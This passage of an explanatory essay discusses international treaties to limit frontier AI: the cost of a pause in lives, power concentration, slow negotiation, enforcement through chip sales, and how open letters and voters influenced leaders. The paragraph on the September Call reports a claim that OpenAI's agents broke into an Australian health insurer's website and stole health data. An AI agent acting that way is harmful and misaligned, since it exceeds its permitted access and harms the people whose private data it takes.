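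A treaty could also delay great benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 6 million more people would die. Counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. It will seem clearly worthwhile to someone who thinks the risk is several per cent and that a pause would remove a good part of it, but not to someone who thinks the danger is speculative or that researchers would learn little during a pause. Most draft treaties would leave existing models available for medicine and science, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

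Another objection is that a treaty could concentrate power. An agency that can inspect every large data centre could favour the countries that control it, and a treaty that lets only a few approved projects continue would give those projects an enormous advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not, and many of its members still resent this. Negotiators could reduce the danger by applying the same limits to everyone, but the leading countries have the least reason to agree. Even without a treaty, though, a few companies and two governments already hold most of the power over advanced AI.

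Treaties are also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and AI has changed greatly in less time than that. Governments could agree on a framework first and let a technical body update the limits, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do for ozone-destroying chemicals. They might also settle for several partial agreements. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation to be inevitable because the United States, the European Union and China regulate digital technology so differently. *The AI power paradox*, an essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, proposes at least three overlapping regimes: one to establish the facts, one to prevent an arms race between governments and one to manage disruption. The UN panel serves the first purpose, but work on the second has barely started.

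Evidence on treaties in general suggests that an AI treaty without penalties would do little. Members could impose an unusually strong penalty by refusing to sell chips to a country that cheated. That threat will weaken as China builds up its own chip industry.

### Where citizens had influence

Open letters probably helped to bring about the Bletchley summit. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an appeal by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded publicly to the statement and announced the summit about a week later. However, the heads of the main AI companies had signed the statement, and Sunak had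 met three of them the week before it came out, so this is better evidence of the influence of experts and executives than of the public.

Later appeals reached more people but achieved less. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but there was no agreement as of early December. A statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence attracted over 100,000 signatures. In a poll of American adults published with it, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe. A treaty might therefore be popular, but voters might not punish a president who refused one.

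Elections explain little about who signed the September Call. Friedrich Merz, Mark Carney and Anthony Albanese all won elections in 2025, when AI was a minor issue. The Call's timing fits events in the summer of 2026 much better. Albanese told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health insurer and stolen health data, and the Call cites recent break-ins. Campaigners had been proposing mandatory tests and an international agency for years, so they may have influenced what the leaders asked for once the leaders wanted to act.

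The Call remains open to new signatures, so citizens of countries such as Japan, France and Britain can ask their governments to sign. Nation.Cymru reported that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, wanted an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so British voters already have a party that supports the idea. In countries that have signed, people can press for laws on testing and incident reporting, which do not depend on the United States or China.

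American voters can influence whether the United States joins a treaty limiting frontier AI, because they help choose the president and the senators who would have to consent to ratification. Some politicians already want to go further than any treaty under discussion. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to press their government, so outsiders have to rely on Xi Jinping's repeated statements about human control of AI. Inspections could test those statements.
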